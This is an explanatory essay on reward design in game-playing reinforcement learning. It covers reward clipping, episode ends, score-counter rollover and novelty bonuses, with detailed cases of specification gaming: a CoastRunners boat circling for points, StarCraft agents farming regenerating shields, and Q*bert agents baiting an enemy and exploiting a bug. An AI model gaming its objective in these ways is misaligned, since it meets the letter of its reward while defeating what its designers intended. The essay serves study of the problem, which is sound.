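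They then tried the same agents, without further tuning, on 28 tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies. This time the agent with adjustable components did much better than the one with the usual Atari settings. Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, so clipping doesn't change them and can't have distorted the objective. But the result shows that settings that look like neutral parts of an algorithm may suit only the games researchers tuned them on.

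### Lost lives and time limits

When an episode ends, Q-learning leaves out the term γ max Q(s′, a′), so it counts no future reward. Researchers can therefore make an agent more cautious without changing the points by treating the loss of a life as the end of an episode, even if the game continues.

Suppose an agent with several lives left can make a risky move that earns 30 points but loses a life, or a safe one that earns 10. It expects to earn another 40 points if it loses the life and 45 if it doesn't. Without discounting, the risky move is worth 30 + 40 = 70 and the safe one 10 + 45 = 55, so the agent should take the risk. If losing a life ends the episode, the risky move is worth only 30, and the agent should play safe even if some of that 45 depends on its remaining lives.

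This rule also makes extra lives worthless. In a game like Asteroids, a person values the extra ship awarded at 10,000 points because it allows for another mistake. An agent whose training episode ends at the first mistake never gets to use it.

Toromanoff and colleagues note that both DeepMind's original agent and Rainbow, among others, ended training episodes at the first lost life but played until the game was over when tested. They considered this unfair to agents trained without information about lost lives, since it helps an agent learn to avoid dying. Machado and colleagues had already recommended ending episodes only when the game is over. Hessel and colleagues also ignored the number of lives in their experiments.

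The practice has nonetheless become a standard option. The ALE has made the number of remaining lives available since version 0.5.0, according to Farama Foundation's *FAQ*. Since 2022 it has also had built-in settings for ending episodes when a life is lost and for clipping rewards. EnvPool's *Atari*, the documentation for a package that runs many copies of a game at once, lists both among its standard modifications. Tensorforce's *Arcade Learning Environment* describes another option, attaching a reward or penalty directly to losing a life. Two research groups can therefore train agents on the same game with different objectives.

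Time limits raise a similar problem. The ALE paper stopped episodes after five minutes of play, and later work often allowed 30. The limit affects the scores that researchers report, and it can also affect what the agent learns. If the algorithm treats running out of time on a clock the agent can't see like dying, it may assign a good position a value of zero. Since 2022, the ALE has been able to report whether the game ended or a limit cut it short. If a limit cut it short, the algorithm can still count the rewards expected from the position.

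Toromanoff and colleagues preferred to stop an episode only after five minutes without any reward, or after 100 hours in total. They couldn't remove limits completely because an emulator bug sometimes left Battlezone stuck, and even 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game.

### Compressing large values

Many later agents use the full rewards and compress large values instead of clipping them. Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method that had become dominant in Atari research by then. Agent57, the leading Atari agent of the time, used it too. The network predicts a compressed return,

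h(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + εx

where ε is a small positive number. Ignoring the last term, a return of 25 becomes about 4, and a return of 1,600 becomes 39. The larger return is still larger, but the network no longer has to deal with such different numbers. Before adding a new reward, the algorithm reverses the compression, so it does the addition in real points.

Compressing the values preserves the agent's preferences when outcomes are certain but can change them when outcomes are random. Suppose one action always earns 100 points, and another earns 220 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble averages 110 points, but the network learns the average of the compressed values, which is about 6.9 for the gamble and 9.0 for the certain 100, so it would choose the certain points. Compression preserves more of the difference between large and small rewards than clipping does, but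 it can make an agent more cautious than it should be to maximize its average score.

DreamerV3, an agent that learns partly from imagined experience and whose developers published it in *Nature* in 2025, uses a stronger compression. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, give the formula:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

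This turns 25 into 3.3 and 1,600 into 7.4, and leaves values near zero almost unchanged. DreamerV3 also divides returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, so that a few extreme results don't set the scale for the rest. These methods let DreamerV3 use the same settings for a wide range of tasks.

To test whether the methods would help other agents, Sullivan and colleagues added them to PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts its policy in small steps, and ran it on 57 Atari games. Without reward clipping, the methods helped PPO a great deal, and symlog helped most. But the modified PPO still did slightly worse than ordinary PPO with clipped rewards. They concluded that clipping is simple and hard to beat, at least in Atari games.

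The alternatives work less well when rewards grow during a game. Dann and Thangarajah built a game called Ponglantis, which starts as Pong and switches to Atlantis once the agent has scored 10 points. Rewards in Atlantis are about 1,000 times larger. Pop-Art made no real progress beyond Pong. As soon as the agent reached Atlantis, the large rewards raised σ, and the points in Pong became too small to learn from. The agent with square-root compression got a little further.

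In a second game, Exponential Pong, the reward for each point doubled every time the agent scored, and both methods essentially failed. Clipping would turn this game back into ordinary Pong, which agents learn easily. Dann and Thangarajah instead split each reward into several parts, none larger than 1, and had the network predict each part separately. A reward of 6.5, for example, becomes 1, 1 and 0.875, with weights of 1, 2 and 4. This method made much better progress in both games. On six ordinary Atari games, it comfortably beat both older methods in three and lost to one of them in another.

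### Losing a million points

A different kind of fault appears when an agent scores very high. Toromanoff and colleagues found that when their agent reached a million points in Asterix, the environment gave it a reward of minus one million, which they called a buffer rollover.

The reward is the current score minus the previous one, which gives the wrong result when the score counter rolls over. A six-digit counter can't go higher than 999,999, so if a player with 999,950 points earns another 50, the counter returns to zero. The reward is then 0 − 999,950 = −999,950 when it should be 50. A person watching would know that the player had reached a million, but the code only compares the two numbers.

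Clipping hides most of this fault during training, because it turns the loss of a million points into a reward of −1. An agent trained on the full rewards would receive an enormous penalty for playing well. The reported score is wrong in either case, and a weaker agent that stopped just short of a million could appear to be the better player. Toromanoff and colleagues saw their agent's scores in Asterix climb to a million and then drop to random values between zero and a million, although it was playing almost perfectly. They saw the same pattern in published results for Rainbow and for Ape-X, another strong agent.

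They found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender. They corrected for it by ignoring very large negative rewards. None of the 61 games they tested has a genuine reward below −1,000, so a loss of a million is almost certainly an error.

### The game's faults and the researchers' faults

One way to tell whether the game or the conversion causes a failure is to imagine an agent that perfectly maximises its points over a whole game. That agent would bowl strikes, hunt ghosts whenever doing so raised its total score, and collect fuel in River Raid if a longer flight earned more points than shooting the container. When a trained agent fails to do these things, the cause is clipping, discounting or insufficient learning. The rollover in Asterix is purely a fault in the conversion, because the agent had earned its points.

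CoastRunners, by contrast, gives points for the wrong thing if the goal is to win. The boat that circled in the lagoon scored more than human players did, so training on the score more faithfully wouldn't have made it finish the race.

The conversion can also make up for something the score lacks. Most Atari games don't deduct points when a player dies, but ending the episode when a life is lost makes an agent more careful. Clipping may push an agent in Ms. Pac-Man towards clearing the maze, which is closer to the objective that Sledge and Príncipe describe. Researchers introduced clipping to make learning easier, though, so it is partly luck if it also brings an agent closer to the game's goal.

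Faults in converting the score into a reward are usually easier to find than faults in the score itself, because researchers can compare the agent's training reward with the game's own score. A Bowling agent that collects many clipped rewards, for example, will still have a poor score. This comparison doesn't help when the score itself is the problem. In CoastRunners, the agent's score was excellent, and someone had to watch the boat to see what was wrong.

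## Collecting the same points again and again

The boat controlled by OpenAI's CoastRunners agent kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Even so, the agent timed its circles in the lagoon to reach the three targets just as they reappeared.

### The boat in the lagoon

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark write in OpenAI's account of the experiment that the team had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for comparing learning systems on racing games. The game gives points for hitting targets rather than for progress around the course, but this makes little difference to someone racing normally, because they reach new targets as they go.

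The agent outscored human players, and it also scored more than a boat can get by completing the course in the normal way. The second comparison is more informative, because the human players may have been trying to win the race rather than maximize their scores. If no normal race can score as much as circling in the lagoon, a lack of racing skill doesn't explain the agent's behaviour. A more skilful agent trained on the same score would have had the same reason to stay there.

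### How large a bonus would make the boat race

Giving the boat a bonus for finishing may not stop it from circling. OpenAI's post doesn't list the game's point values, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose each target is worth 100 points, the three in the lagoon return every 10 seconds, and an episode lasts 120 seconds, just long enough to complete the course. A boat that circles earns 300 points twelve times, or 3,600. A boat that races hits 25 targets and gets a 500-point finishing bonus, for a total of 3,000. The circling boat scores 20 percent more, the same margin by which the real agent beat human players.

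For racing to pay better, the finish bonus B has to satisfy

2,500 + B > 3,600

so it must be more than 1,100 points. A designer who looked only at the finish line would have no way of knowing this, because the figure depends on what a boat can earn in the lagoon.

The bonus needed for racing to beat circling also depends on the time limit. In a ten-minute episode, a boat that circles throughout earns 18,000 points, and a boat that races straight away needs a bonus of more than 15,500 to beat it. Even with a bonus that large, racing straight away wouldn't be the best plan, because the boat could circle for eight minutes, earn 14,400 points, and then complete the course for the same bonus.

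Without a time limit or discounting, no finite bonus for finishing can outweigh the points from circling indefinitely. At 30 points a second, circling earns more than a million-point bonus in a little over nine hours. There is also no best time to leave for the finish, because one more turn around the lagoon would always add 300 points.

Discounting makes the value of endless circling finite, but it also shrinks the bonus for finishing. The usual Atari settings are γ = 0.99 and 15 decisions a second. With these settings, if the boat hits a target every 3.3 seconds in the lagoon and every 4.8 seconds on the course, the lagoon is worth about 153 points at the start and the targets on the course about 94. The finish is 1,800 decisions away, so the bonus counts for only 0.99¹⁸⁰⁰ of its value, or about 14 billionths. It would have to be more than 4 billion points to make up the difference. If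 the researchers clipped the rewards, a bonus of any size would count the same as a single target.

Changing the targets works much better. If they didn't return, the lagoon would be worth 300 points once, and racing would score more even without a bonus. Having them return every 15 seconds instead of every 10 would also be enough, because circling for two minutes would then earn only 2,400 points, less than the race with its original 500-point bonus.

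Dharna and colleagues conclude that researchers can't judge a reward without looking at the whole environment. Giving an agent points for items along a path can get it to follow the path, but if the items come back, the agent may collect the same ones repeatedly instead. Dharna and colleagues think the boat probably wouldn't have learned to circle forever if the track had no lagoon, or if its designers had placed the targets slightly differently.

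Amodei and Clark proposed three ways to get the goal from another source without changing the game. An agent could learn by imitating people, nearly all of whom would try to complete the course. People could also rate the agent's episodes or share the controls with it. Amodei and Clark suggested that a very small amount of such feedback might have prevented the circling. Finally, the agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, which might favour finishing because that is usually the aim of such games.

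The post describes problems with inferring a reward from other games. If leaving the road carried only a small penalty in those games, the agent might conclude that it doesn't matter much in a new setting where the stakes are higher. A neural network that infers rewards can also give high values to situations that don't correspond to any reasonable goal. The post doesn't test any of the remedies on CoastRunners, so it doesn't show how little feedback would have been enough.

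### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Researchers had reported circling agents before 2016. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. To guide it, they added a reward for riding towards the goal, but no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

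Adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn is called reward shaping. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduce the bicycle's problem to a short row of positions with a goal at one end. Each step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If each step towards the goal also earns 3 points, a step forward gains 2 points overall and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point and leaves the bicycle where it was. If it can do this forever, it will eventually earn more than the goal is worth.

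The remedy in the slides is to take away 3 points for every step back. Going forward and back then loses 2 points overall, as it did before the shaping, but the bicycle still earns extra points for moving toward the goal.

The slides present a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which makes this remedy general. The researcher gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential. This can be any function of the situation, though a useful one is higher when the agent is closer to success. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, the researcher adds

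F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its ordinary reward. Suppose γ is 1 and the agent goes from A to B to C and back to A. The added rewards are

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

When γ is 1, every potential in the loop is added once and subtracted once, so the added rewards total zero, however long the loop is. With γ below 1, the total for a single loop may not be exactly zero. But the discounted total of the added rewards after n steps is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, the current state and the number of steps.

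The theorem says that this kind of shaping never changes which policies are best. The proof is short. In the original task, the value of taking action a in situation s and playing perfectly afterwards satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over what might happen next. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and write Q̂(s, a) for Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Q(s′, a′) is Q̂(s′, a′) + Φ(s′), the equation becomes

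Q̂(s, a) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the original equation with r + F as the reward, so Q̂ gives the correct values for the shaped task. In any situation, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. Shaping also lowers the values of any policy by Φ(s), so a policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is nearly optimal in the original.

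The points in CoastRunners can't have this form. In the invented example, one turn around the lagoon earns the boat 300 points and returns it to the same place with the same three targets standing. If the points were a difference of potentials, Φ(s) − Φ(s) would have to equal 300, but it is always 0.

The score cannot serve as its own potential. If Φ is the total on the scoreboard and γ is 1, then F is the change in score. But when γ is 1, the theorem requires that every way of playing eventually end the game and that the potential then be zero. Players in a real game keep their points at the end, so the score does not meet this condition. If it did, a boat with 3,600 points would lose all of them when the game ended, and circling would gain it nothing.

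A researcher who wanted to guide the boat could put markers along the course and set Φ to −100 times the number left to pass. The boat would earn 100 points for passing each marker, lose 100 for going back past it, and earn nothing for circling in the lagoon. Φ has to depend on the markers left to pass, not just on the boat's position. On a track that returns to its starting line, a full lap is also a closed loop, so a potential based on position alone would give no points for completing it.

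Potential-based shaping would still fail if the researcher only added it to the game's score. The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, and under the CoastRunners score, that policy is circling. The researcher would first have to replace the score with a reward for finishing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind post, obscures this requirement by using the game as an example of shaping that isn't potential-based. It describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward and finishing quickly as the intended goal. But according to OpenAI, the points were the game's own score, so the agent had no reward for finishing that better shaping could have preserved.

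The ideal potential would be the value of each situation under perfect play, because every situation would then have a value of zero in the shaped task, which would make learning easy. But anyone who knew those values would already have solved the task, so Ng and colleagues used rough estimates instead. In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid, losing 1 point per step and moving in its chosen direction 80 percent of the time. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, where the distance divided by 0.8 is approximately the number of points the agent would lose on the rest of the journey. In another, the agent had to collect flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it already had.

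*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that other kinds of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the researcher can assume more about the task. *Reward Shaping*, a chapter of course notes, calls this a partial converse, because the proof needs an assumption about which moves between situations are possible. If a reward follows the rule, the researcher doesn't have to check its effect in each game. A reward that breaks the rule may still do no harm in a particular game. The invented version of CoastRunners with a 15-second return breaks it, since each turn around the lagoon still earns 300 points, but racing is better over two minutes.

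### Loops in StarCraft and Atari

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge repeated the bicycle mistake in a different form. It consists of small battles in StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit. To help the agents learn, the challenge rewarded them for damaging an enemy's health or shields. But units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, recover their shields over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers behind the challenge, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to leave such enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and then damage them again.

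The agents gained reward when the enemy's shields went down but lost none when the shields recovered. With a potential based on the enemy's remaining strength, they would have lost those points during the recovery and earned nothing by waiting. No skilled player would call the agents' tactic good play, since an enemy left alive can keep shooting. In this case the researchers had written the reward themselves, so they could correct it without changing a game's official score.

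Toromanoff and colleagues found loops in five Atari games with ordinary game scores. In Bank Heist, the bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent learned to take the same bonus over and over until time ran out. Agents in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham quickly found very similar loops and spent the rest of training on them.

Unlike the lagoon loop in CoastRunners, these loops gave poor scores, so an agent that perfectly maximised its points would have left them. Bonuses that reappeared made the loops possible, but the agents stayed because they hadn't learned a higher-scoring way to play.

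The discount factor partly explains why an agent stays in the loop. With the usual γ of 0.99, leaving for 10 seconds without points is worthwhile only if what follows is at least four and a half times as valuable as the loop. The agent must also have tried leaving often enough to learn this. In Kangaroo, an agent collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next one. Toromanoff and colleagues suspected that clipping made this worse by hiding any larger reward for changing level.

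The rule of ending play after five minutes without reward wouldn't stop an agent that keeps collecting the same points, because the loop keeps producing small rewards. A shorter overall time limit would reduce the repetitions but wouldn't give the agent a reason to go elsewhere.

### Dying to stay on the first level

In Road Runner, an Atari game based on the cartoon, the player runs from the Coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking him out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a "Score Exploit" that learning agents were already known to find. If the agent dies at a precise moment on the first level, it has to repeat part of that level. Agents learn to die at that moment because they score more by repeating this part than by playing the second level, which takes a long time to master.

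Dying moves the agent back to a point where it can collect the same birdseed again, whereas in CoastRunners the agent waits for the targets to reappear. Each repetition uses up a life, so the agent can do this only a limited number of times unless it earns new lives along the way.

In a hypothetical game, an agent has three lives. It can earn 3,000 points per life on the first level but only 1,000 on the second, because it has hardly practised there. It earns 9,000 points if it loses all three lives on the first level, but only 6,000 if it completes that level for 3,000 and then loses all three on the second. If it learned to earn 3,000 points per life on the second level too, moving on would earn it 12,000. But an agent that keeps dying on the first level gets little of the practice it needs on the second.

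Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum where a human player would never get stuck. At a local optimum, small changes to the policy lower the score, although a very different policy would raise it. A person who had tried the second level a few times would expect to improve, and would probably want to see the rest of the game anyway.

Dying on purpose can be good play. People competing for arcade records sometimes sacrifice extra lives to gain points, and a good player might give up a life on the first level if it raised the final score. The agent's mistake is to act as if its current weakness on the second level were a fixed part of the game.

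Researchers could remove the incentive to die and repeat a section by ending each training episode when the agent loses a life. Points from the repeated section would then not count toward that episode's total. However, the same setting makes agents undervalue extra lives in other games.

### Baiting an enemy in Q\*bert

The best-known Atari exploits came from agents trained by a different method. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested a simple evolution strategy, a kind of algorithm from the 1970s, on eight games. The algorithm starts with a neural network whose 1.7 million parameters are random. In each round it makes 798 altered copies of the network, and each copy plays one game. It then ranks the copies by score and combines the changes in the best 50, giving more weight to higher scorers. Each training run used 400 processors for up to ten hours.

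The method needs no discount factor because it compares total scores for whole games. The researchers at the University of Freiburg also left rewards unclipped and continued each episode after a lost life, so that the agent could learn strategies that used several lives. It could therefore learn to make sacrifices that an Atari agent with the usual settings would have no reason to make.

In Alien, the best agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where new enemies appeared to destroy them as they arrived. This is a reasonable tactic, but the agent couldn't tell when its invincibility had run out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues noted that agents trained on the full score sometimes neglected the main objective to pursue large rewards.

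In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, and each landing changes a cube's colour. Changing every cube completes the level. A snake called Coily chases the player. One agent collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to change all the cubes. It waited until Coily was next to it and jumped off the pyramid. Coily jumped after it and died too. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing Coily were enough to earn another, so it could repeat this indefinitely.

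This reward keeps returning, like the targets in the lagoon, but the agent dies as part of the loop. The extra life replaces the one it loses, whereas in Road Runner dying sends the agent back to easier points. If Coily were worth fewer points, or an extra life required more, the agent would run out of lives and the loop would end.

Some human players already knew the trick. In a thread that mckafka99 (2018) started on the AtariAge forum after the discovery made the news, a player called FujiSkunk described two ways of luring Coily to his death for unlimited points on the first level. One was to jump off the top of the pyramid just as Coily landed there, which FujiSkunk said worked every time and recommended to anyone who was "that bored". A good player would probably agree that repeating the trick soon stops being much of a game, even though it takes timing and breaks no rule that the program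 enforces.

### A fault in the program

Another Q\*bert agent completed the first level and then hopped from cube to cube, apparently at random. The game stayed on the first level, the cubes began to blink, and the score rose to almost a million points before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know why. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such stories from researchers, the previous best score for a learning program was around 24,000.

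The agent couldn't do this reliably. The researchers tested the same network 30 times, varying the opening by having the agent do nothing for up to 30 moments, and it got a low score in 22 of the tests. The best of their three training runs averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. Because a few scores were enormous and many were ordinary, the average isn't typical of either group.

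In the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, Warren Davis, who had worked on the original arcade machine, said, "This certainly doesn't look right," but he wasn't familiar with the Atari version's code and didn't expect the arcade version to behave the same way. The BBC also reported that no human player was believed to have found the agent's tricks.

The forum discussions cast doubt on that. FujiSkunk knew how to bait Coily and also recognised the blinking cubes, saying they had appeared often enough to be a bug in the game. The bug happened when Coily was still on the pyramid at the end of a level and the player moved the joystick while the bonus was counting up. FujiSkunk usually died before noticing any extra points. In another thread, started by LS650 (2018), a second player remembered seeing the same thing once on a real console.

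Recollections posted after a news story are weak evidence, and some players suspected a fault in the emulator, the software that imitates the console. But about a month later, a player called gsampson35 reported reproducing the bug on his own console and posted a video. He followed the agent's route through the level, paused for a split second when it ended, and then moved. If his account is right, the fault is in the original game. The agent turned an occasional accident into a way of scoring that worked at least some of the time.

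In 2020, ChildOfCv, a contributor to LS650's thread, suggested a cause. The game stores a list of horizontal positions, one for each row where objects can fall, and keeps the timer for the end-of-level bonus in the next byte of memory. Another bug sometimes makes Coily move two spaces at once. If this takes him below the bottom row, the program writes his position past the end of the list, over the timer. The timer then never reaches zero, so the bonus never stops. ChildOfCv hadn't tested the theory, but it would explain why the level fails to end and why Coily disappears from the screen.

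Whatever its exact cause, Q\*bert's blinking level differs from the lagoon and from Coily's repeated deaths because the program has stopped following its own scoring rules. In the other two cases, the program awards points as its designers wrote it to, but the agent can collect them too often. A designer who saw the boat circling might still defend the value of a target, but nobody intended an end-of-level bonus to continue indefinitely. Correcting the program would fix this, but it would mean altering a game that researchers had chosen partly because they hadn't written it.

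Arcade record-keepers often ban glitches, and a skilled player who wanted an accepted record would have to avoid this one. Krakovna and colleagues argue that when people use Atari games only to test learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether the agent exploits a loophole, because finding one shows that the algorithm can achieve the objective it was given. That is a fair judgement of the algorithm's ability to find points, but exploiting the loophole makes the score a poor guide to anything else. A program that cleared level after level of Q\*bert for 24,000 points would appear about forty times worse than one that got stuck after the first.

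## Scores too rare or too discouraging to learn from, and rewards for novelty

The agents in Q\*bert and CoastRunners found points easily, but in unintended places. In a few Atari games, the score instead stays at zero for so long that an agent learns nothing from it, or falls so often at first that the agent learns not to play.

In Q-learning, if every estimate starts at zero and the agent hasn't yet scored, the error in each update is zero, so the estimates don't change. The agent keeps acting more or less at random until it happens to earn a point.

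### The first key in Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a pyramid whose first level has 24 rooms. To earn any points, the player must first climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump from there to a raised platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy, climb a third ladder and take a golden key, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). DeepMind's 2015 agent scored 0 after 200 million frames of training, or about 39 days of play at normal speed.

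If random play got through each of these seven stages one time in five, it would reach the key once in 5⁷, or 78,125, attempts. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

That is rare, but it will happen if an agent trains for long enough. Burda and colleagues therefore doubt that a lack of exploration fully explains the early scores of zero. They note that later agents reliably averaged about 2,500 points without a special exploration method. Those agents then got stuck, because later rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. A reward 300 decisions away counts for 5 percent of its value when γ = 0.99 and 74 percent when γ = 0.999. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 was enough on its own to greatly improve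 the results of Burda and colleagues' agent.

The score can also mislead an agent that has learned to collect points. The first level has four keys and six doors. Each key opens any door, but only once, and two doors block the way to the last room. The player must save two keys for them and leave two of the easier doors shut, even though opening those would earn points immediately.

### Losing points by trying

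Pitfall is harder still. It has only 32 rewards in 255 rooms (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, *Go-Explore*, 2019). The rewards average 3,500 points, for a maximum score of 112,000, but many actions lose the player a few points. Agents trained on this score learn to stand still or move back and forth near the start.

Standing still is a reasonable thing for an untrained agent to learn, given how badly it plays. Suppose it loses 200 points per game by exploring and finds one treasure in every hundred games, which adds an average of 35 points per game. It then loses 165 points per game on average by exploring and none by standing still. An agent that explored well would score far above zero, but an agent that stands still never learns to explore well. Clipping the rewards makes the problem worse, because a treasure then counts for no more than a single small penalty.

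Tennis discourages beginners in the same way. An agent that can't yet return the ball loses almost every point it plays, so it learns not to serve. Toromanoff and colleagues argue that this happens even when episodes have a time limit. The final score doesn't show the problem well, because an agent that never serves scores 0, which is eight points above the average human score of −8 listed in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020).

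In River Raid, the agent gets plenty of points, but they discourage it from collecting the fuel it needs. Suppose shooting a fuel container earns 80 points, and collecting it would bring another 1,000 points half a minute later. The usual Atari discounting reduces those 1,000 points to about 11, so shooting the container gives the higher return. An agent could predict exactly what fuel does and still shoot it. More exploration wouldn't fix this, since the agent already encounters fuel often.

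### What players already know

Someone who has never played Montezuma's Revenge can still guess in the first room that ladders are for climbing, skulls are dangerous, and a key probably opens something. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that Atari games rely on this sort of knowledge because their designers made them for people.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people play. They built a small platform game resembling Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and angry pink creatures. They then made versions that looked different but kept the same structure and shortest route. For each version, they recruited 120 people online, told them only that the arrow keys were the controls, and asked them to finish as quickly as possible.

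| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
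| Plain blocks hidden among identical decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original version, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When the key and door were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Hiding which blocks were objects slowed people down more than hiding what the objects were, so much of a player's advantage seems to come from the idea that things that stand out are worth visiting. Many people quit the last version before finishing, even though Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, so the 20-minute average probably understates how hard it was.

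To check whether the changes had simply made the screen harder to read, Dubey and colleagues trained an agent on altered versions of a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces would support the player made no significant difference to the agent. It needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, which the researchers attributed to a built-in feature of its neural network. This is decent evidence that the changes kept people from using their knowledge, although the agent's averages include only training runs that succeeded.

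Knowing what games are usually like can also lower a player's score. In another test, Dubey and colleagues had 30 people play a game that showed a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. The players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent acting at random collected almost four times as much reward. The same kind of assumption leads people to finish the race in CoastRunners, which also lowers their score.

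### A reward for unfamiliar screens

Researchers have mostly not tried to give agents this knowledge. They have added a second reward, which the agent gets for reaching situations it hasn't seen before:

rₜ = eₜ + iₜ

Here eₜ is the reward from the game and iₜ is a bonus for novelty. The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a situation. If the bonus on the nth visit is 1/√n, the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. But an Atari screen rarely repeats exactly, so the agent needs a way to recognise screens similar to ones it has seen.

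Burda and colleagues' method, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. The first has random settings that never change, and it converts each screen into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. During training, the second network learns to produce the same list for the screens the agent visits. The bonus for screen x is the squared difference between the two:

i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

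where f is the fixed network and f̂ is the one that learns. A neural network usually makes smaller errors on inputs like those it has trained on, so the bonus is high in a new room and shrinks as the room becomes familiar. Burda and colleagues first tried the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained the second network on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new ones.

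The network predicts the meaningless numbers that a fixed network outputs, rather than the next screen, because some things stay unpredictable however often the agent sees them. An agent with a bonus for prediction errors could watch television static and collect the bonus forever, which researchers call the noisy TV problem. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen, so its output contains no randomness.

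Burda and colleagues trained their agents with "sticky actions", a common setting in which the software sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking its new one. When they changed the bonus so that it depended on predicting what came next, the agent went back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and averaged 400 points. It couldn't predict whether one more step near the boundary would take it across, so it always got a bonus there.

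With random network distillation, agents averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for the human reference and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and one longer run visited all of them and completed the level once. Agents that received only the bonus still found more than half the rooms, and they had to collect keys to see what was behind the doors.

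Burda and colleagues also let the novelty return continue past game over, since an agent that has just died can still see new things in the next game. They ended the score return at game over, because otherwise an agent might find a reward near the start, end the game on purpose and repeat this endlessly, much as agents did in Road Runner.

Even with the bonus, the agent found no treasure in Pitfall and averaged −3. In Montezuma's Revenge, it rarely saved keys for the last two doors, because the novelty it could expect there didn't outweigh the points it could get by opening other doors first. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a skull or walked between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent had seen few of them.

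### Returning first, then exploring

Ecoffet and colleagues, then at Uber AI Labs, thought that novelty bonuses had two weaknesses. First, an agent uses up the bonus as it explores. If it gets halfway through one maze and then wanders into another, little bonus remains along the way back to where it stopped. Second, the random actions that help it explore also make it likely to fail on the way to a distant place it already knows. Their method, Go-Explore, addresses both by recording where the agent has been and returning it to one of those places before it explores further.

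In the 2019 version, the program shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels with a few shades of grey, and treats screens that look the same at this size as one "cell". It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as cells it has seldom visited.
2. Restore the emulator to the moment when the agent reached that cell.
3. Take up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous one 95 percent of the time.
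4. Save any new cells, and replace the saved route to an old cell if the new route scores more or gets the same score in fewer steps.

The exploring phase uses no neural network. In the invented example, random play gets through each of seven stages one time in five, so each stage takes five tries on average. If the program always continued from its furthest point, it would need about 35 tries to reach the key, compared with 78,125 if every attempt started from the beginning. The real program also spends time on less useful cells, but it still avoids most of the extra tries.

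This produces a list of button presses that works only if the game behaves identically each time. A second phase trains a neural network to play reliably with sticky actions. The network starts near the end of a good route and learns to score at least as much from there as the route did. It then starts from earlier and earlier points until it plays from the beginning.

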